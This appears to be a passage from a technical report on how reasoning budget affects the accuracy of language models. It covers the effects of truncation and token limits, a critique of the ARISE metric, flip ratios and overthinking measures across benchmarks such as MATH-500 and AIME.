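Suppose ten chains are running and seven have the correct answer. Five of those seven then finish. Of the five still running, two have the correct answer, and a third then switches to it. Accuracy among running chains has fallen from 70% to 60%. The loss of the five finished chains lowered it by 30 points (from 70% to 40%), and the switch within the remaining chains raised it by 20 (from 40% to 60%).

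The researchers measured both terms on MATH-500 and on OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain and made the copy give an answer while the original continued. The next table shows the changes in percentage points from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384.

| Model and problems | Accuracy of running chains | Within the same chains | Mix of chains |
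|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH-500 | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Llama 8B, MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B, MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500, longer limit | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

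In every row, the chains that kept running became more accurate on balance. Wherever accuracy among running chains fell, the change in which chains were still running accounts for the whole decline. The evidence is weakest in the last row, where the 95% interval for the change within the same chains runs from −4.4 to +21.8.

A net gain in correct answers can hide some that turned wrong. To measure these losses, the researchers selected 379 points at which the 1.5B model already had the correct answer, regardless of how the chain ended, and ran four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

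This estimates what a model loses when it is already right, so it leaves out the wrong answers that further thinking corrects. The possible gain from stopping earlier is smaller still. Stopping each chain at its best point, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model.

An answer forced in the middle of a chain can also be wrong without affecting the final answer. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a false "correction" that gave the model a wrong answer. Only 32% of the answers forced immediately afterward were correct, but 94% of the continuations reached the correct answer.

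*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives a larger estimate of harm. For six models, accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 to 13.4 points between its peak and the end of the reasoning. Choosing the peak from the same noisy data used to measure the drop probably inflates these figures. But the study includes models of up to 32 billion parameters, while *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* stops at 8 billion and tests only math. Larger models or other tasks could show more harm.

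The changing mix of chains cannot explain every published fall in accuracy. When a scaling curve scores every question at every budget, finished answers stay in the average, so the mix does not change. The falls that Gema and colleagues found with imposed budgets therefore need another explanation.

### Answers that run into a limit

Accuracy may fall because the model reaches a length limit before it finishes its response. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and researchers often set a lower limit on output. A response that reaches either limit may contain no final answer, and graders usually count such a response as wrong. If a higher effort setting makes responses longer while the limit stays the same, more of them will fail in this way.

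Muennighoff and colleagues report that when they told their model to use up to 512 steps, its responses to 12 of the 30 AIME24 questions exceeded the context window, and accuracy dropped sharply. With 40% of the responses unfinished, accuracy could hardly have exceeded 60% however well the model reasoned. The failure matters to users, who get no answer, but the remedy may be a larger context window rather than less reasoning.

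A token limit can also create most of an apparent relationship between length and accuracy. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* sorted reasoning chains by natural length and found that accuracy fell by 9.1 points per 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and 8.6 for the 7B model. Comparing only problems with the same official difficulty level barely changed these declines. But about 40% of the chains had reached the 4,096-token limit, and excluding them reduced the declines to 2.4 and 1.1 points.

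Leaving out unfinished responses is not a safe correction, because the hardest questions are the most likely to produce them, and the remaining responses are therefore an easier sample.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that token limits were not the main cause of their results, because raising the limit beyond 16,000 tokens improved accuracy little and they had used 32,000. That evidence concerns average accuracy, so many of the longest answers could still have been unfinished. Hassid and colleagues provide better support for the conclusion, since they excluded unfinished answers and still found that the longest remaining answers were much less accurate.

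*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) also argues that limits explain only part of the fall. It tested models on the same questions at several budgets and measured the share of questions on which a correct answer became wrong at a larger budget. On GPQA, this share was as high as 25.8%. Excluding budgets that left many responses unfinished reduced the share, but it remained substantial.

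Guessing could account for some of those losses. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of four budgets would go from a right answer to a wrong one at least once on 53% of questions. The count also excludes gains, and the most common pattern in the study was a wrong answer becoming right.

### Rising curves made by cutting reasoning short

Token limits can cause the opposite error. If they cut off responses at the smallest budgets, accuracy can rise with budget just because more responses finish.

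Wu showed how easily this happens by capping the number of tokens four models could use on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose with the cap for all four, including two that had no training on long chains of reasoning. Wu set the largest cap at a length that each model exceeded on fewer than 10% of questions, so accuracy at that cap was roughly the model's ordinary accuracy. The models with short answers began to lose correct answers when the cap was about 100 tokens below the length they needed, but s1 could still answer some questions correctly with only a third of its original reasoning.

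Wu then extended the reasoning with "Wait" and averaged the results over repeated runs.

| Model | No "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, 3.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B, is a net change of three answers out of 90. R1-32B, the most accurate of the four, did not improve.

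Verma's results show how much a few small caps can inflate a slope. With a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's responses were unfinished and its accuracy was 51.55%. With a cap of 512 tokens, 3.0% were unfinished and accuracy was 92.04%. The slope between these two caps is 158 points per 1,000 tokens of allowance, compared with 2.2 between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

The larger cap did cause the higher accuracy, so the positive slope is correct in that sense.

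### A design that isolates the effect of the budget

To find out whether a larger budget lowers accuracy, researchers should run the same questions at every budget. They should set the budgets themselves instead of sorting answers by natural length, because Gema and colleagues got very different results from the two methods.

The analysis should then compare all the answers at one setting with all the answers at another, including those that used more or fewer tokens than intended. Dividing the difference in average accuracy by the difference in average tokens gives a causal slope, which is the accuracy gained or lost per extra token when someone raises the setting. Fitting a line to the length and correctness of individual answers would bring back the problem that errors make answers longer. Even with this design, a setting may change more than the amount of thinking. For example, a high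 effort level could also change how a model uses its tools.

Each question needs several runs at each budget, because a single change from right to wrong may be due to chance. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* ran eight new chains on each of 367 problems. On five problems, at least five of the eight chains reached the correct answer early and then lost it. The researchers would have expected none if every problem had carried the same risk. Repeated runs can identify the questions on which further thinking consistently does harm.

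Finally, researchers should report unfinished responses separately from wrong answers, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) does. Suppose a model produces these results at two effort levels.

| Result | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 74% |
| Wrong | 18% | 12% |
| Unfinished | 2% | 14% |

From medium to high effort, accuracy and the share of wrong answers both fall by 6 points. If the unfinished responses had been completed, accuracy could have been anywhere from 80% to 82% at medium effort and from 74% to 88% at high effort. These ranges overlap, so the results cannot show whether more thinking helps or harms the model's answers.

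Researchers can settle this by raising the limit and repeating the test, as Verma recommends whenever a low score comes with many unfinished responses. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), which found that 65% of responses on one benchmark were unfinished, suggests choosing a limit that keeps unfinished responses below 5%. If that is impossible, researchers can follow *Seeking in Space* (2026), which marks any result with more than 15% unfinished responses and leaves it out of the ranking.

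## ARISE: scoring each question and enlarging the penalty for losses

When researchers run the same questions at every budget, they can see which answers changed as well as how average accuracy moved. ARISE (Adaptive Resolution-aware Inference Scaling Evaluation) uses this information to score each question separately. It gives less credit for a gain, and a larger penalty for a loss, when the change took many extra tokens. Yin and colleagues released the metric in October 2025 and published an expanded version in July 2026.

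### Changes that an average hides

A model that gains ten correct answers and loses ten others keeps the same accuracy, although 20 of its results have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in compressed language models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Six compression schemes changed accuracy by at most 2 points on seven benchmarks, but five of them flipped many answers between right and wrong, in one case 13.6% of them.

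Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a changed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. In one 70-billion-parameter model, compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset most of the losses.

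Flips also occur between equally accurate models. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one classifier with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2% of images.

### The formula

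For each question, ARISE compares neighboring budgets. If the answer goes from wrong to right, the question gains the smaller token count divided by the larger. If it goes from right to wrong, the question loses the larger count divided by the smaller. An unchanged result counts as zero. ARISE adds up these amounts over all the steps and averages the totals over the questions. With *a* for correctness (1 or 0) and *t* for tokens on question *i* at budget *j*,

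$$\text{ARISE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}d_{ij}\,R_{ij}^{-\operatorname{sign}(d_{ij})},\qquad d_{ij}=a_{ij}-a_{i,j-1},\qquad R_{ij}=\frac{t_{ij}}{t_{i,j-1}}.$$

Here *d* is the change in correctness and *R* is the token ratio. The exponent of *R* is −1 for a gain, which divides the gain by *R*, and 1 for a loss, which multiplies the loss by *R*.

In the first run of the ten-question example from the first section, the model got six questions right at low effort, eight at medium and seven at high. Suppose every question took twice as many tokens at each step.

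| Step | Positive flips | Negative flips | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5 |
| Medium to high | 1 | 2 | 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 2 = −3.5 |

The total is −4, and dividing it by the number of questions, ten, gives an ARISE score of −0.40. The pairwise slope for the same run is positive, at 6.1 points per 1,000 tokens. ARISE is negative even for the first step, where accuracy rose by 20 points.

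ARISE also corrects the ranking of models A and B, which both lost 10% of their questions but had token ratios of 3 and 11, respectively. If neither model had any positive flips, A scores −0.30 and B scores −1.10, so B, the more wasteful model, now ranks lower.

Yin and colleagues chose ratios because the same increase in tokens is proportionally larger on easy questions than on hard ones. An extra 1,000 tokens doubles the thinking on a question that took 1,000 but adds 10% on one that took 10,000.

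Like the corrected slope, ARISE can give too much weight to tokens. The penalty for losing 1% of questions at a token ratio of 26 is the same as for losing 13% at a ratio of 2.

Yin and colleagues also assume that every question takes more tokens at a larger budget, which may not hold for models that control the length of their own output. If a model uses fewer tokens at the larger budget, a positive flip adds more than 1 to the score and a negative flip subtracts less than 1.

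### A question that flips three times

ARISE uses only neighboring budgets, whereas the pairwise slope uses every pair. Take a question that is wrong, right, wrong and right again at four increasing budgets. Its score is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_1}-\frac{t_2}{t_1}+\frac{t_2}{t_3}.$$

With 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the question's score is 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1. The question counts heavily against the model even though the model started with a wrong answer and ended with a correct one.

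Comparing every pair would add one more term, *t*<sub>0</sub>/*t*<sub>3</sub>, for the change from the first budget to the last, which is 0.125 in the example. Yin and colleagues object that this term would reward the final success while ignoring the failure in between, and that the reward could exceed the penalty for that failure. The second objection is wrong, because when token counts increase, the reward *t*<sub>0</sub>/*t*<sub>3</sub> is always below 1 and the penalty *t*<sub>2</sub>/*t*<sub>1</sub> is always above 1.

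Whether the question deserves −1 depends on what the score is for. The earlier flips do not matter to someone who will run the model only at the largest budget, where its answer is right, but they do matter to someone who may change the budget later, because they show that the answer is unstable.

### The case for larger penalties

Yin and colleagues argue that the main purpose of test-time scaling is to turn wrong answers into right ones, so a metric should penalize the reverse. A model that uses more tokens and loses a correct answer has wasted computation and made its result worse. They therefore put no limit on the penalty but keep the reward for a gain below 1. The score for a whole benchmark is also below 1 and has no lower limit.

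Research on model updates offers some support for enlarging the penalty for losses. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software that makes new mistakes on a user's old photos after an update, which feels like a step backward even if total errors have fallen. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that such losses can disrupt later steps in a workflow.

This argument is strongest for someone who already relies on a model at one budget and is considering a larger one. Someone choosing a budget for the first time doesn't yet rely on any of the model's answers, so a lost correct answer matters as much to them as a gained one.

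Even for existing users, the size of the penalty is hard to justify. At a token ratio *R*, a gain adds 1/*R* and a loss subtracts *R*, so one loss cancels *R*² gains, or four gains at a ratio of 2 and 100 at a ratio of 10. The paper explains why a loss should count for more than a gain, but not why its relative weight should grow with the square of the token ratio.

### Adaptive sampling

A single run can make a flip look real when the model was only guessing, so Yin and colleagues run each question three to ten times at each budget. After at least three runs, they calculate the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for both correctness and token count. They stop when the two add up to less than 0.5, or after ten runs:

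$$\frac{\sigma_a}{\mu_a}+\frac{\sigma_t}{\mu_t}<0.5.$$

ARISE then uses each question's average correctness and token count. A question that drops from nine correct runs out of ten to seven therefore counts as a loss of 0.2, multiplied by its token ratio.

The rule treats right and wrong answers differently. One right answer in three runs gives a coefficient of variation of 1.41 for correctness, while two right answers give 0.71, although the standard deviation is the same. Three matching results give zero, even if all three are wrong.

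With GPT-5 on AIME, the procedure took 501 runs for 60 questions, or about eight per question. After ten runs each, 28 questions had still not met the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would have required 588 runs and made the score only slightly more stable.

Adaptive sampling accounts for much of ARISE's stability. Over five repetitions, ARISE's coefficient of variation averaged 0.14, compared with 0.28 for the pairwise slope. But with single runs, ARISE varied at least as much as the slope, especially on GPQA Diamond. The repeated runs in adaptive sampling also help the slope, reducing its variance by 54.2%, compared with 76.1% for ARISE.

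The researchers also compared adaptive sampling, at an average of five runs per question, with exactly five runs for every question. The fixed five runs reduced the variance of ARISE by 31.4%, and adaptive sampling reduced it by 57.5%. The 31.4% figure is surprisingly low, because averaging five independent runs should reduce the variance by about 80%, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

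### Results for 22 models

gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 had negative ARISE scores on all eight text benchmarks, although their slopes were all positive. The other 19 models had only positive scores. The next table gives some of the AIME results.

| Model | ARISE | Pairwise slope (points per 1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.453 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.366 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.294 | 0.2 |
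| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.032 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.334 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −0.403 | 2.1 |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B have almost the same slope but very different ARISE scores. The paper explains the difference by showing how often answers flipped at each step. The accuracies in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model and step | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy |
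|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low to medium | 20.0% | 0% | 70.0% to 90.0% |
| GPT-5, medium to high | 3.3% | 0% | 90.0% to 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low to medium | 23.3% | 6.7% | 56.7% to 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium to high | 10.0% | 6.7% | 73.3% to 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, low to medium | 30.0% | 0% | 40.0% to 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium to high | 6.7% | 10.0% | 70.0% to 66.7% |

Both gpt-oss models lost correct answers, but GPT-5 never did. Yin and colleagues describe the losses as severe, but they affect few questions. Every percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests the figures cover only 30 of the 60 AIME problems. In that case, gpt-oss-120B lost two correct answers at each step, and gpt-oss-20B lost three at the second step.

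In another test, the researchers took the AIME results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and changed some correct answers to wrong ones at the next budget. Changing 10% of them lowered ARISE by 27.1% and the pairwise slope by only 3.5%. ARISE also varied less when the researchers added 30% noise to the token counts. Its coefficient of variation was below 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the slope.

### A negative score does not mean lower accuracy

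No later study appears to have adopted or criticized ARISE, so it lacks independent tests. The calculations from here on are this report's own. They apply Yin and colleagues' formula to the published results and to simple invented cases.

On AIME, gpt-oss-120B scored −0.334 although its accuracy rose from about 57% to 77%. Over the two steps, it gained 33.3% of the questions and lost 13.3%. If the gains had added nothing to the score, the losses would have needed an average token ratio of about 2.5 (0.334/0.133) to produce it. Because the gains did add something, the true ratio must have been higher, about 3.3 if it was the same for every flip. These are rough estimates, because the table of flips may cover only half of the questions and the score uses averages over several runs.

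ARISE can therefore be negative even when accuracy rises. If the token ratio *R* is the same for every question, ARISE is positive only if gains outnumber losses by more than *R*² to 1. The 120B model had 2.5 gains for every loss, so its score would be positive only if *R* were below about 1.6.

The same square can explain why changing correct answers to wrong ones affected ARISE so much more than the slope. Suppose a model gains correct answers on a share *g* of the questions and loses none. If a share *l* of the questions then changes from correct to wrong, the slope falls by *l*/*g* of its original value. ARISE starts at *g*/*R* and falls by *lR*, which is *R*²*l*/*g* of its original value. A token ratio *R* of 2.8 would make ARISE 7.7 times as sensitive as the slope, as in the paper's test. This greater sensitivity comes from the chosen weights, so it is not independent evidence that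 the weights are right.

ARISE also shares two limitations with the slope. First, it does not measure accuracy, since a model that is always right and one that is always wrong both score zero. GPT-5 could have scored at most 0.30 on AIME because it already answered 70% of the questions correctly at low effort. Second, extra tokens do not lower the score when no answer changes.

### Whether the gpt-oss losses are real

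The gpt-oss models are the paper's clearest examples of negative scaling, but OpenAI, which developed them, reports much better results at high effort. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the following accuracies on AIME without tools, shown here beside those implied by the table of flips.

| Model | Source | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, AIME 2024 | 56.3% | 80.4% | 95.8% |
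| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Yin and colleagues | 56.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI, AIME 2024 | 42.1% | 80.0% | 92.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI, AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Yin and colleagues | 40.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

The sources roughly agree at low effort. At high effort, the accuracies implied by Yin and colleagues' figures are 16 to 19 points lower for the larger model and about 25 points lower for the smaller one.

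The token limit could explain part of the gap. Yin and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens of reasoning, and OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20B uses more than 20,000 per AIME problem on average, so some of its longest responses probably reached the limit. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, four other reasoning models left 6.8% to 11.4% of their AIME responses unfinished under the same limit. A larger limit might have removed any losses caused by unfinished responses. ARISE cannot distinguish an unfinished response from a wrong answer, and it penalizes both more heavily because they are long.

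Results on other benchmarks also suggest that high effort usually helps these models. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20B rose from 56.8% at low effort to 66.0% at medium and 71.5% at high. Its ARISE score on that benchmark is nevertheless −0.327. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that both gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium. However, OpenAI also reports that from medium to high effort, gpt-oss-20B fell from 42.6% to 38.0% on a simulated airline customer-service benchmark and from 12.9% to 10.8% on a difficult set of health conversations.

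### Random flips lower the score

Noise moves a slope up as often as down, but it pushes ARISE below zero. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of answering a question correctly at both budgets. With one run at each, a positive flip and a negative flip are equally likely, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The loss counts for more, so the expected score is

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{R}-R\right).$$

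If the model gets a question right half the time and the token ratio is 3, this is −0.67, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

Repeated runs reduce this bias but do not remove it, because averages over several runs still differ by chance and ARISE weights falls more heavily than rises. The next table shows the expected score for the same question. In the last row, sampling stops after three runs if they all agree and otherwise continues to ten.

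| Runs at each budget | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.42 |
| 10 | −0.23 |
| 3 or 10, depending on agreement | −0.41 |

Adaptive sampling does little better here than three runs, although it uses more than eight on average. If a question's true accuracy is 50%, the first three runs agree a quarter of the time, and sampling then stops with a measured accuracy of 0% or 100%. In practice, the bias may be closer to the value for ten runs, since only two of the 60 questions met the threshold within six runs with GPT-5 on AIME.

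The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many questions the model answers inconsistently across runs. If 30% of the questions were like this one and the model's answers to the rest never changed, noise would lower the score by 0.20 with one run and 0.07 with ten.

Random flips are common. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that most of the closed models it tested changed their answers about as often when asked the same question again as when the answer options were reordered. Flips also cluster on questions where the model is uncertain. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested four compressed versions of one model and found that 86% to 100% of the flips occurred on the 16.3% of questions where the original model gave its preferred answer a probability below 70%.

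Hariri and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that match the way an experiment was run. For ARISE, this would mean repeating the whole sampling procedure, including the rule for when to stop. Repetition would show how much the score varies, but it would not reveal the score's downward bias, because every repetition has the same bias.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study of compressed models that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software or changing how it groups requests. Researchers could correct ARISE in a similar way by running each budget twice and counting the flips between the two runs. They would then weight those flips by the token ratio from the real comparison between budgets and subtract the result from the score. The token ratio between the repeated runs would be close to 1, so using it as the weight would hide the bias.

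### More budgets raise the score for gains

The ARISE score also depends on how many budgets researchers test. Suppose 30% of the questions change from wrong to right between 1,000 and 9,000 tokens. With only those two budgets, the token ratio is 9 and the score is 0.3/9, or 0.03. Adding a budget of 3,000 tokens splits the range into two steps, each with a token ratio of 3. Each gain happens in one of those steps, so the same model's score triples to 0.3/3, or 0.10.

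The same extra budget reduces the penalty for losses. If 10% of the questions changed from right to wrong, the score would be −0.90 with two budgets and −0.30 with three.

If *m* equal steps cover a total token ratio of *R*, a gain adds *R*<sup>−1/*m*</sup> and a loss subtracts *R*<sup>1/*m*</sup>. Both approach 1 as *m* grows. Without random flips, ARISE then approaches the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy, regardless of token use.

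This makes the published ranking unreliable, because OpenAI's models had three effort levels and most of the others had only two modes. A fair comparison would use the same number of budgets for every model, with similar token ratios between budgets.

### Published scores that do not fit together

Some of the published scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. If every question takes more tokens at the larger budget, each gain adds less than 1 and each loss subtracts more than 1, so ARISE cannot exceed the net gain in accuracy.

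Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.294 on AIME, so switching thinking on must have raised its accuracy by at least 29 points. With two settings, the slope is the gain in accuracy divided by the extra tokens. At the model's published slope of 0.23 points per 1,000 tokens, a 29-point gain would take more than 120,000 extra tokens, almost four times the experiment's limit on reasoning. At least one of the two scores must therefore be wrong or come from a different setup.

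Claude Opus 4.1's score of 0.493 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, also looks too high. For the score to be right, the model must have answered at most 51% of the questions correctly without thinking. Even if thinking had raised accuracy from zero to 100%, the typical token ratio would have to be about 2 or less to produce a score this high.

Neither problem affects the formula, but finding out which published scores are correct would require the raw answers and token counts.

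## Measures that follow each answer as reasoning continues

ARISE weights every flip by the token ratio, which causes many of its problems. Other measures track what happens to an answer as the model keeps reasoning, without weighting by tokens. Zhou and colleagues count the correct answers a model gains and loses as its budget grows. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* compares each reasoning chain's accuracy at its most accurate point with its accuracy at the end. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, check whether a model that reached the right answer still had it when it finished.

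All three measures rely on forced answers, which researchers get by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. The next table shows an invented chain of 2,500 tokens, cut every 500 tokens. At each cut, the model gives its most likely answer, then ten more sampled partly at random.

| Cut | Thinking tokens kept | Most likely answer | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
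| 0 | 0 | wrong | 2 |
| 1 | 500 | right | 6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | wrong | 4 |
| 3 | 1,500 | right | 9 |
| 4 | 2,000 | right | 9 |
| 5 | 2,500 | wrong | 3 |

### The flip ratio and the marginal gain

Zhou and colleagues define the marginal gain (they call it marginal utility) as the change in accuracy from one budget to the next, 500 tokens later. Their flip ratio is the number of negative flips divided by the number of positive flips:

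$$M(t)=A(t+500)-A(t),\qquad F=\frac{N_-}{N_+}.$$

A flip ratio above 1 means the model's answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In the example, the most likely answer has two positive flips and two negative ones, so the ratio is 1, and the answer is wrong at both the start and the end.

The net number of flips determines the change in accuracy, so the flip ratio is above 1 exactly when accuracy falls over the interval in which the flips were counted. Whether the ratio is above 1 can therefore depend on the interval chosen.

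On GPQA Diamond, R1-32B's flip ratio rises from 0.28 at 2,000 tokens to 1.18 at 10,000 and 2.84 at 16,000, while its marginal gain falls from +1.7 points to −0.2. The ratio first exceeds 1 at 10,000 tokens, where accuracy also peaks. Because accuracy rose up to that point, this makes sense only if the ratio at each token count covers the flips that come after it. The next table compares the ratio with the change in accuracy over three possible intervals.

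| Budget | Flip ratio | Change from previous row | Change to next row | Change to 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.28 | | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | +6.8 | +4.3 | +4.9 |
| 6,000 | 0.74 | +4.3 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| 8,000 | 0.93 | +2.3 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.18 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| 12,000 | 1.67 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 16,000 | 2.84 | −1.8 | | |

Looking back fails at 10,000 tokens, where accuracy had risen but the ratio is above 1. Looking ahead to 16,000 fails at 8,000, where accuracy falls but the ratio is below 1. Looking ahead to the next row fits every budget except 16,000, which has no next row. The paper's definition of a flip refers to consecutive budgets, so the last of these is the most natural reading, but it leaves the highest ratio in the table unexplained. (The marginal gains in the same table look back to the previous row, although the paper defines them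 as looking ahead.)

The flip counts for AIME are harder to interpret. According to the paper, each row counts every flip from that budget through 16,000 tokens. But the row for 1,000 tokens has 142 positive and 31 negative flips, a net gain of 111 correct answers on only 60 problems. Negative flips rise to 83 by the last row, although a later start leaves fewer steps in which a flip could happen. That last row starts at 16,000 tokens, so it should contain no flips. The counts would still be too large if each row covered only one step, since 60 problems can't flip 173 times in one step. Unreported repeated runs could explain both the large counts and the paper's odd accuracies.

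The paper also reports that the AIME ratio passes 1 at about 7,000 tokens, although accuracy peaks at 12,000. It attributes the difference to the flip ratio being more sensitive to unstable answers. If both measures covered the same interval, though, the ratio would have to pass 1 where accuracy peaks. The crossing point is also uncertain. There were 60 negative and 55 positive flips at 7,000 tokens, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.18 for their ratio. Treating the flips as independent gives a much wider interval, about 0.76 to 1.57.

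Even a correctly measured flip ratio does not show how many answers changed. If each GPQA ratio does cover the interval up to the next row, R1-32B changed about 19 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. It gained roughly 23 correct answers and lost 21 between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, then gained about 5 and lost 9 between 12,000 and 16,000. The ratio was highest in the last of these intervals because the model gained so few correct answers, even though it also lost fewer than in the previous one. Reporting both counts would show this and avoid dividing by zero when there are no positive flips.

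Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the negative flips on AIME. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then decided that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 its reasoning became repetitive. Budget forcing may encourage these flips, because adding "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider, but the paper reports a similar flip ratio beyond 10,000 tokens for chains that ran long without forcing (1.31, compared with 1.42 with forcing).

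### Cutting a chain at every step

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers*, from October 2026, uses a more detailed procedure called step-wise truncation probing. For each of 963 questions, the researchers collected 16 chains from each of six open-weight models. They cut every chain at paragraph breaks into steps of about 256 tokens, then had the model answer 16 times from each cut.

Let *L*(*k*) be the number of thinking tokens kept at cut *k*, and *P*(*k*) the share of forced answers that are correct. The reference point *k*\* is the earliest cut with the highest share, and *n* is the end of the chain. The two measures are

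$$\text{Overthinking Ratio}=1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)},\qquad \text{Accuracy Degradation}=P(k^*)-P(n).$$

In the invented chain, cuts 3 and 4 tie at nine correct answers out of ten, so *k*\* is cut 3. The Overthinking Ratio is 1 − 1,500/2,500, or 40%, and the Accuracy Degradation is 90% − 30%, or 60 percentage points. The next table gives the averages for the six models. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

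| Model | Overthinking Ratio | Degradation, all | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 41.1% | 7.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5% | 9.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.4% | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| R1-7B | 66.7% | 13.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 25.6 | 15.4 |
| R1-14B | 64.8% | 9.5 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| R1-32B | 68.6% | 8.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 12.4 |

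A high Overthinking Ratio can occur with little Accuracy Degradation. Qwen3-30B has the highest ratio and the lowest degradation. The ratio was highest on MATH-500, at 79%, where the average degradation was only 1.8 points. On easy problems, a model often settles on the right answer early and keeps it while generating many more tokens.

The Overthinking Ratio is also misleading when a model never answers a question correctly. Accuracy is then zero at every cut, so all the cuts tie. The earliest is cut 0, which makes the ratio 100%, the same as for a question the model could answer without thinking. The study includes these flat curves in its averages. A high ratio can therefore come from questions that are too easy or too hard, and readers need the accuracies to tell which.

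### From the first correct answer to the last

Caldarella and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June 2026, start from the first correct prefix, the shortest opening part of a chain from which the model gives the right answer. They call any thinking after that point overthinking. It is "verbose" if the final answer is also right and "harmful" if the final answer is wrong. With *z*<sub>*i*</sub> equal to 1 if the answer after step *i* is right and 0 otherwise, and *N* for the last step, a chain shows harmful overthinking when

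$$z_i=1\ \text{for some } i<N\quad\text{and}\quad z_N=0.$$

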